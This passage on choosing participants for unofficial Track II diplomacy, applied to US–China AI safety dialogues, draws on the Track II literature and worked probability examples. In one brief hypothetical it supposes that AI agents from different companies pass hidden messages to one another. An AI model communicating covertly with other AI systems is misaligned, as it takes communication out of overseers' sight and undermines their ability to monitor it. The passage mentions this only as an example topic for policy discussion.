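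The organiser could also hold the talks without the adviser and arrange a briefing afterwards. If the briefing conveys 70% of the ideas, the result is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50. Inviting the adviser is better if the share of candour the experts keep in the adviser's presence is larger than the share of ideas a briefing conveys. If the experts keep 50% of their candour, the organiser should choose the briefing. If they were used to the adviser and kept 90%, the organiser should invite the adviser.

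An agreement on AI needs two governments, but the example so far covers only one. Suppose that one delegation has the adviser, while the best-connected person in the other is a scholar with a 0.2 chance of being heard. The chance that both governments hear the idea is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.14. With a retired official on each side, it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.20. An organiser who already has a very well-connected American may therefore gain more by improving the Chinese delegation than by adding a second well-connected American.

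Some research supports this. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) describes Cuhadar's comparison of four unofficial Israeli–Palestinian processes. Ideas that reached only one side's decision-makers had less success, however close the participants were to those decision-makers.

### What practitioners recommend

In Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), Peter Jones of the Ottawa Dialogue warns organisers about relying on well-connected people, often retired senior officials, because they are few and tend to think alike. The closed circles that Shah described in India and Pakistan had a similar problem. Jones sees no easy way out of Kraft's dilemma between influence and independence. Organisers can only stay aware of it and keep working to stop the discussion from becoming an exchange of official positions.

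In their USIP handbook *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, Burgess and Burgess (2010) pay more attention to character and connections than to rank. They suggest choosing people who have time for the process, get on with others and have a reputation for honesty. They particularly value "mid-level leaders", such as prominent religious or civic figures, who can often reach both officials and a large following. They would also include hardliners, because talking only to moderates can't change hardliners' minds, but would exclude anyone with no interest in peace.

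For talks on AI safety, Guest and colleagues recommend mostly technical participants and no official government representatives. They also suggest inviting people with varied opinions of the other country, so that outsiders cannot dismiss a delegation as all hawks or all doves. Much of their other advice on whom to invite comes from Burgess and Burgess and from an earlier book by Jones, so agreement among the three sources is weaker evidence than it seems. Guest and colleagues did not search the historical literature systematically, and they acknowledge having little experience of AI safety dialogues.

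Allen, Badr and colleagues (2013) drew on interviews with 80 organisers and participants in Europe and the Middle East for *Bridging Divides*, a Princeton policy workshop report. They noticed that most dialogues with Iran included only retired diplomats or military leaders. They proposed adding journalists, congressional staff and sceptics of a nuclear deal, partly so that these people would be less likely to try to wreck the deal later.

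All of this advice is based on experience. An organiser who has run dozens of meetings probably knows which guests will ruin a discussion, but seldom finds out how a different delegation would have done.

Researchers have measured much less. Fisher and colleagues report that decades of studies on contact between hostile groups support giving participants equal status, a shared task and institutional backing. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Jones also lists equality as a condition for a good workshop. The studies concern relations between the hostile groups, so they do not show whether a general silences an engineer from the same country. Evidence on how ideas reach governments comes mostly from single cases. None of this evidence shows how many officials a delegation of twelve should include.

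Organisers could collect some of this evidence. Allen and colleagues propose short surveys of participants before, during and after a dialogue, and independent evaluators to assess the results. In a survey, participants could say anonymously whether they had held anything back and why. An organiser could also have an official attend half the sessions, chosen at random. If participants raised ten new ideas without the official and six with the official there, they were about 60% as candid in the official's presence, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. After a briefing, the organiser could check how many of the ideas an official remembered. Several such meetings would give rough values for the two shares in the worked example.

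### Keeping officials from silencing others

Officials can affect a discussion even when they try to speak for themselves. CSCAP's *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy*, a collection about security networks in the Asia-Pacific, quotes a regular participant in these meetings as saying that serving officials repeated their government's position even after beginning with "this is my personal view". When one of them didn't, the participant said, "it causes some confusion".

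The simplest solution is to keep officials out of the meeting and tell them about it afterwards. The Southeast Asian institutes that Kraft studied did this, meeting the region's foreign ministers once a year from 1993, according to CSCAP.

However, a briefing after the meeting loses detail, and the official cannot ask whoever proposed an idea what they meant. Bringing that person to the briefing would help. Fisher and colleagues also cite an argument by Hussein Agha and others that a dialogue needs a senior political insider as its mentor. Such a person could look after the results without attending the sessions.

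Officials could instead attend only part of the meeting. They would do less harm on the last day than on the first, because when an official opens a meeting by stating policy, everyone else from that country learns what they are not supposed to contradict. If the officials arrive later, the others can talk freely for a day and then decide together which ideas to present. By then a proposal belongs to the group, so no professor has to defend it alone in front of a superior. However, the officials miss the early conversations, and participants may drop their most unusual ideas before the officials arrive.

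In at least one case, organisers gave officials their own meetings. During talks on Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova, they consulted the official mediators and held unofficial meetings for people taking part in the formal negotiations. According to Allen and colleagues, these meetings let the negotiators think more creatively and produced principles that later led to several formal joint declarations. Officials may find it easier to speak freely among people under the same constraints.

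Organisers can also divide participants by subject. In 2012 the Ottawa Dialogue had four strands, including nuclear stability and conventional military forces, according to CIPS's *Afghan President Hamid Karzai Endorses Ottawa Dialogue* (2012). Its nuclear group later agreed on a paper about strategic stability, while retired intelligence officials met separately, according to the University of Ottawa's *Dialogue amidst conflict*. Guest and colleagues repeat Jones's example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared knowledge of the job might help them get past a disagreement that had stopped the main group.

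In an AI dialogue, a technical group could work out what counts as a failed safety test while a policy group discusses when one government should tell the other about a failure. Officials would sit only in the policy group. Somebody has to attend both groups, or the policy group may promise to report things that engineers cannot detect. A scientist who advises a government, such as Zeng Yi, could attend both, although members of the technical group might then be more careful about what they say.

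Splitting participants into groups can also separate them from their superiors. Chinese professors probably speak less freely in front of a Chinese vice minister than American professors do, so the organiser could put the vice minister in a group where the other Chinese participants work for someone else.

Explaining the limits of each participant's influence, as Guest and colleagues recommend, also makes a refusal easier to interpret. A researcher who won't promise to share a laboratory's test results may have no say in the decision. Organisers could also ask officials to make clear, when they speak, whether they are stating policy, explaining the thinking behind it or guessing. However, a young scholar who learns that another participant advises the ministry may speak less.

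### Matching the mix to the purpose

Jones observes that critics of Track II are often criticising a dialogue that was the wrong kind for the occasion. A few well-connected people may be able to calm an urgent dispute, but they are unlikely to produce new policies if they are attached to existing ones.

To explore a new AI risk, an organiser needs mostly independent experts. Suppose researchers find that AI agents built by different companies can pass hidden messages to one another. Neither government is likely to have a position yet, so a serving official could only keep quiet or risk inventing one. A delegation of twelve might have nine or ten researchers, with two or three retired officials to explain what a ministry would need to know before acting. Guest and colleagues advise against spending much time on military uses of AI at such meetings, because national security encourages people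 to think about beating a rival. They also recommend rules against sharing details that could help others build more powerful systems. A serving adviser could get a briefing once the experts agree on what they have found.

To test a specific proposal, an organiser needs more people who know what their government could accept. If the proposal is to report serious AI incidents within 24 hours, a recently retired official can predict which department would object, and a serving adviser can say whether the objection still applies. The delegation needs fewer engineers than before, but it should have at least one who knows how long a company takes to work out what went wrong. It should also include a sceptic, because people who already like a proposal are poor judges of whether Congress or the Chinese military would tolerate it.

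The unofficial American–Iranian talks may be an example of this kind of work. Allen and colleagues compare proposals from them with the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. From 2008, two former American diplomats, Thomas Pickering and William Luers, published some of the proposals with the academic Jim Walsh. One unofficial proposal would have limited uranium enrichment to between 3.5% and 5%, and under the agreement Iran stopped enriching above 5%. Ordinary power reactors use fuel in about that range, so the negotiators could have chosen the limit on their own. Jones thinks the dialogues probably did not cause the deal but did help the two sides understand each other's concerns.

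Officials may not use a proposal even if they were in close contact with the people who developed it. In 1995 Israelis and Palestinians held talks in Stockholm in close contact with senior officials on both sides. The participants reached an understanding of what a final agreement would contain, but formal negotiations did not follow.

When the purpose is to find out what the other government wants, serving officials are useful even if they only repeat its position. Pacific Forum (2024) explains that the American side of the old nuclear dialogue wanted to learn China's priorities, including which subjects Chinese officials and experts refused to discuss and why. A Rocket Force officer's refusal to discuss missile numbers would reveal much more than an independent expert's.

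Keeping a channel open when official talks stop depends more on people who will keep coming and whom both governments trust to deliver a message than on new ideas. Retired officials suit this role well, especially if each delegation also has a serving adviser who can reach a decision-maker quickly. The Express Tribune reports that American and Chinese participants held unofficial nuclear talks in Shanghai at a time when official talks had restarted only briefly before stalling.

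Inviting other countries may make it easier for serving officials to attend during a crisis. In February 2021, when American–Chinese relations were very poor, scholars and current and former officials from China, the United States, Japan, Russia and South Korea met online (Shingler, 2021, *IGCC Hosts Track 1.5 Dialogue on Northeast Asia*). But including more countries may narrow the agenda. According to CSCAP, China kept Taiwan and the South China Sea out of similar regional talks.

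Many dialogues try to serve several purposes. At a forum of the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, former officials and experts discussed global AI governance alongside trade, alliances and coming summits between the two leaders, according to the committee's *Forum on Asia Pacific-Security's Track II Dialogues*. People who can cover so many subjects are well suited to keeping a channel open, but they are unlikely to notice a new way an AI system could fail.

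A channel also needs some new members, or it becomes the closed circle that Shah described. If a group of twelve replaced its two longest-serving members each year, each member would serve six years. That is a little longer than the three to five years that participants in the nuclear dialogue thought they needed to trust each other, and ten of the twelve would already know one another at the start of each year.
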